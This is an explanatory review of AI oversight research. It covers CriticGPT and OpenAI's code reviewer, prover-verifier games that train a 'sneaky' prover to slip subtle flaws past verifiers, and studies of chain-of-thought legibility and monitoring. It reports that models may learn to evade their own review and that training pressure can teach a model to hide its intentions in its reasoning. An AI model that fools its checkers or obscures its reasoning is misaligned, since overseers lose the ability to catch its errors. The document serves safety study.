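Suppose one critique has two quoted passages and a score of 1.0, while another has five and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one does. A larger modifier favors longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but report more false ones. The researchers tried four values, which gave critiques with two to five quoted passages on average, and used four passages as the standard setting. They did not know which balance would be best for collecting RLHF data.

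### How CriticGPT compared with people

Contractors tested the critics by comparing four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. The human critiques came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and look things up.

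On inserted bugs, the raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard. The result shows that CriticGPT was better than the people OpenAI employed for this work, though the researchers thought some people could surely beat it.

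They also compared CriticGPT with larger and smaller models. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. This estimate is a rough extrapolation and applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on.

The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which earlier contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. On these, CriticGPT's critiques had a win rate of 62.8% against human critiques and 62.7% against ChatGPT's, according to a table in the appendix of the paper by McAleese and colleagues. The paper's abstract reports only the comparison with humans, and OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports the one with ChatGPT, so both give 63%. The margins of error are two to three points, but at an unusually low confidence level of 69%. Conventional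 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, and still clearly above 50%.

The researchers tested human-machine teams by giving contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than people produced alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, which is no higher than the rate for CriticGPT alone.

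Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT could not help the human-AI team outperform the AI alone. McAleese and colleagues are more positive, because no search setting gave CriticGPT alone as good a combination of completeness and accuracy as the team achieved. The people evidently helped by removing false claims, but there is little sign that they found bugs the model had missed.

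### The "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they marked down only 6%.

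The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from a separate check with no such selection, so the two figures don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. Suppose unaided contractors would mark down 6 answers in every 100, and CriticGPT flags 25 answers that include all 6. Contractors would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers even without seeing a critique. To measure the effect of the critiques, the researchers would have needed a group of contractors to rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. The experiment does show that CriticGPT could find hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI was using, on subjects outside its training.

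### Whether critiques lead to better training

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether help from CriticGPT leads to better-trained models. They assumed that contractors who catch more bugs will give ratings that train a better model. They note that this assumption could be wrong, since a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

In one experiment, the researchers could measure whether people made the right choice. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and it had only one attempt at each, whereas the researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times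 to get the solutions. Still, this test is closer to a rater's real task than counting bugs in a critique.

CriticGPT's tasks were also easier than much of the work people now give to AI. The answers in its training data averaged only 300 to 400 tokens, and the model could not look at other files in a project. The researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to in a single comment.

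### From CriticGPT to OpenAI's code reviewer

In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline, but it is unclear whether contractors ever used them routinely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as research that shaped its methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had worked on CriticGPT, so the judgement is well informed, although it was made in the context of reviewing code for software developers rather than rating answers for RLHF.

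Their new reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It can read a whole project and run the code, which lets it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. The researchers want it to make a comment only when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. Developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks used in training, where catching as many errors as possible matters more. The right balance therefore depends on what the critic is for, which partly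 answers the question the CriticGPT paper left open.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. It also reviewed every pull request within the company, where authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This is good evidence that developers found the comments useful, but weaker evidence that the comments were correct. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written. Trębacz had sometimes dismissed a comment as wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was correct. The CriticGPT experiments had used tampering to address this difficulty.

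The same model writes and reviews the code, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles, and it could learn to write code that gets past its own review. Authors acted on 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human code. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is evading its own checks.

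Independent data on AI reviewers is less encouraging. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's size and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. The 16.6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because Zhong and colleagues counted specific suggestions that developers adopted, across many companies' tools, while OpenAI counted any code change made in response to a comment. Developers may also ignore good advice, but the gap between AI and human reviewers is too large to dismiss.

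### When help makes people worse judges

A critic can draw attention away from the problems it misses. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. When they did, they accepted 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and concentrated on the places it had flagged. They reported more low-severity issues than in reviews done from scratch, and they saved no time because they had to check ChatGPT's comments. The set-up closely resembles the CriticGPT experiment, in which contractors worked from pre-filled forms and seldom added comments of their own.

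Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes model-written critiques among its methods for helping human raters, but warns that people might always defer to a persuasive explanation. Jain and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this on fact-checking. Their AI checker was right about 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters, but people did better on the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where the AI was least confident. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%. When Jain and colleagues also showed the AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence, people relied on it too much. The evidence also stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

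A critique falls somewhere between these two forms of help. The quoted code lets a reader check the claim, but the comment also tells them what to conclude. Checking may not be enough. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who were asked to research GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, people who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers judged more accurately when the model was wrong.

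The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in AI safety tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Without help, groups of three raters gave the right answer to 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. When they could see Sonnet's three best candidate answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. In another method, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in most of them. This raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but reduced accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

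Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They tested suggested answers rather than critiques, so CriticGPT might not have the same effect. But correcting the AI's mistakes is the main reason to keep a person involved, and McAleese and colleagues did not measure how often their teams caught bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

A model that replaces the human judge makes different errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked whether work complied with a set of rules. Detailed accounts of how the work had been done made some of the models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss more errors.

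*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) examines critics in an automated search for good machine-learning set-ups, where a critic's advice affects which options the search tries next. The search could tolerate errors with no consistent direction, but not errors that consistently pushed it the wrong way. McAleese and colleagues saw a similar risk in consistently biased labels. More capable critics did less harm, but no level of ability guaranteed that a critic was safe. Rules for when to ignore the critic reduced the average loss, though on some datasets the search could still do worse than with no critic.

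## Prover-verifier games for solutions that people can check

CriticGPT helps people find mistakes in code that a model has already written, while the Games subgroup tried to make the model's work itself easier to check. It took a large model from the GPT-4 family and trained it with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only right answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, so its solutions grew longer. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

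Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model, especially for problems it often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones.

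### The game and its theory

To keep solutions legible, the subgroup adapted a game that Anil, Zhang and colleagues had proposed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In the original game, a weak but trusted verifier answers a yes-or-no question, and a more powerful prover tries to get it to answer yes, even when the correct answer is no. One test question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. If there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected that patch.

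Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover goes first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information. If the verifier goes first, the prover will exploit any weakness in the verifier's rule, so the verifier does best with a rule that accepts true proofs and rejects every false one.

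Kirchner and colleagues applied this to written solutions, which the verifier scores for how likely they are to be correct. They defined checkability by two properties:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a game in which the verifier moves first and the prover always gives its best response. Under the theorem, the two players are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy, exactly when both properties hold. So in theory, training that reaches an equilibrium produces a prover whose solutions the verifier can reliably check.

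Real models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. In the theorem, the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but a language model samples its solutions at random and can learn only some rules. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is possible, which may not be true when the verifier is a deliberately weak model. And training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore aimed for approximate versions of both properties.

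### A round of training

Each round begins by training the verifier on a mixture of correct and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the same kind of comparison formula as a reward model in RLHF.

The prover then trains against this verifier. The prover is a single model that gets instructions for one of two roles, chosen at random for each problem. In the helpful role, its task is to write a correct and convincing solution. In the sneaky role, it must introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out.

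The prover's solutions go into the training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the data changes. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school problems, and trained the prover and the verifier on separate halves.

### Why a correct solution can score badly

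The main reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role, and the same amount as a penalty if it does not. Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the helpful role, with an average score of 0.5:

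| Solution | Verifier score | Difference from average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

The second correct solution earns less than the mildly convincing wrong one. This violates a condition of Theorem 1, which requires every solution that fits the role to earn more than every solution that does not.

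Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because the reward worked better in practice. They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave a flat penalty to every solution that did not fit its role. With that reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training steps to fool the verifier from one round to the next. The researchers suspected that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. A very small classifier could indeed tell the two roles apart throughout this training. With the main reward, the classifier was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last.

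### How weak the verifier should be

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth of that power, training was unstable, and the provers were weak and their solutions hard to follow. One such prover answered a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool.

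Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. But they could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the pattern. If the pattern is real, a developer has to choose the gap between prover and verifier carefully, and it is unclear where human readers fall on this scale.

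To test the verifiers further, the researchers trained new provers solely to fool them, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks beat verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

### What people could check

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds for each and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each model. Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the starting model's.

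The helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, but it achieved only about half the gain that came from training for correctness alone. The missing half is called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues say that stopping the correctness-only training early would have given a less accurate but more legible model, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

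The study left out problems for which a model's 128 sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round, so the results provide little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems. The researchers labelled solutions as correct based on their final answers, but asked contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A contractor who rejected a solution because of bad reasoning, even though its answer was right, would apparently have been counted as mistaken.

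In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models trained on synthetic grade-school maths gave invalid reasoning with 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems. If OpenAI's correctness-only model also did this, some of the contractors' extra "errors" may have been sound judgements.

### The evidence on sneaky solutions

The abstract of the prover-verifier paper also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This would suggest that tricks that fool a small verifier also fool people, but the evidence comes only from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice should have made them better at spotting later flaws.

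GPT-4's piece-by-piece ratings of the solutions give some independent support. Over the rounds, the average piece of a sneaky solution became more valid while the worst piece remained clearly flawed, which fits with the mistakes becoming more isolated. However, some of the published examples are not very subtle, such as one from the fourth round that states that November has 11 days.

The pilot was also the only human test of a simpler method, in which the prover was given no roles and was trained only to score well with the verifier. The method made the verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but contractors did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. A more robust verifier may therefore not be enough to make solutions legible to people.

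Kirchner and colleagues thought the sneaky prover might help train critics. It could supply flawed solutions automatically, whereas contractors had to insert bugs by hand for CriticGPT. But the sneaky prover is trained to produce flawed solutions, so its errors, like the inserted bugs, may differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

### Known answers and free reasoning

The method needs problems with known answers, because training requires knowing which solutions are correct. This is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, which is most useful when nobody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a prover trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legible solutions in subjects without them, but they could not test this because they used only one set of easy, fairly standard problems. The method also needs subjects in which words can justify an answer,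 unlike face recognition, which people do easily but can hardly explain.

Another limitation is that the prover's solution was also its chain of thought, the text in which a model works towards an answer. Requiring this text to be legible may have made the model worse at solving problems. Kirchner and colleagues proposed letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a legible proof. They thought this could reduce the legibility tax. It would also avoid training pressure on the chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its intentions.

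Kim and Lee (2026) tested this proposal with small open models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so the rewriting lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%.

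That last figure probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is. Kim and Lee put the gap in OpenAI's experiment at about 20 percentage points (60% against 80%), while theirs was nearly 35. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the loss. They also ran no human study and observed only that the translations became shorter and better structured.

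Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, so even a perfect translator may justify that answer in an entirely different way. Such a translation is enough for checking a maths solution, but a reader who suspects bad intentions would still need the original reasoning to see why a model did something.

Others have worked on the verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) develops verifiers that check reasoning one step at a time, with mathematical guarantees that hold even if an adversary wrote the reasoning. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to express problems as formal constraints, which conventional software can check. Persuasive wording doesn't affect this check, but the check is worthless if the model mistranslates the problem.

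### Whether chains of thought stay readable

The correctness-only experiment resembles how developers later trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning usually rewards these models only for correct final answers, not for how they reach them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for switching languages made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance, which is a legibility tax in a much larger model.

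Evidence is mixed on how far the problem extends. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a clear final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. But a later research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 experiment with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Much of R1's apparent gibberish may therefore have come from how the original host ran the model.

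Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also found little sign of a problem. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an AI judge rated the reasoning of five models on hard problems that the models had solved correctly. They scored 97% to 99.9% for legibility, with R1 at 99.2%. The judge rated only whether a person could follow the text, so confused or wrong reasoning could still score highly. OpenAI's contractors had the harder task of judging whether a solution was correct.

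In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a test closer to OpenAI's. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave increasingly long portions to two much weaker models, to measure how much the reasoning helped the weaker models reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

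In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) suspect that reasoning becomes stranger when a model has to learn something new. They trained three small models on grade-school maths and had other models guess the answers from partial chains of thought. For two of the models, reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned from worked examples. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. If the same holds for larger models, their reasoning will be hardest to read on problems at the limits of their ability.

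Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can achieve. Their definition of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that wrote ordinary English and was always right would count as having drifted, because people sometimes get the answer wrong. The theorem therefore does not clearly prove that the legibility tax is unavoidable. They reply that on problems too hard for people, human-like reasoning would be wrong, so if a correct answer followed it, the words must have changed their meaning. The theorem does not show how much reward would be lost, and they have not yet tested it in experiments.

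Final answers may be getting harder to read too. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes research by Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald, who found that AI prose relies more than human writing on grammatical constructions known to slow readers down. They attribute this to training that rewards correct and efficient answers over successful communication. OpenAI's maths solutions had become longer rather than denser, but in both cases the training did little to reward writing that was easy to follow.

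### Whether to train on the reasoning

Many safety researchers are wary of the obvious remedy, which is to reward readable chains of thought as the prover-verifier game did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions as a valuable but fragile opportunity, and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising a model when a monitor finds bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. The prover-verifier game instead rewards solutions that a verifier finds convincing, but it also trains the model to change the text that people would want to monitor.

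Training only the final output does not completely solve this problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model trained to give safe-looking answers may also learn to make its reasoning look safe. This is another reason to use a separate translator, since training the translator does not change the solver.

OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but later discovered that it had accidentally done so for some models. It found no clear evidence that this made the models harder for people to monitor. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The result is reassuring about these models, but does not show that stronger training pressure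 on chains of thought would be harmless.

Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason outside the usual sequence of steps. A translator could still turn such a model's answers into solutions that people can check, but people would have less written reasoning to monitor.
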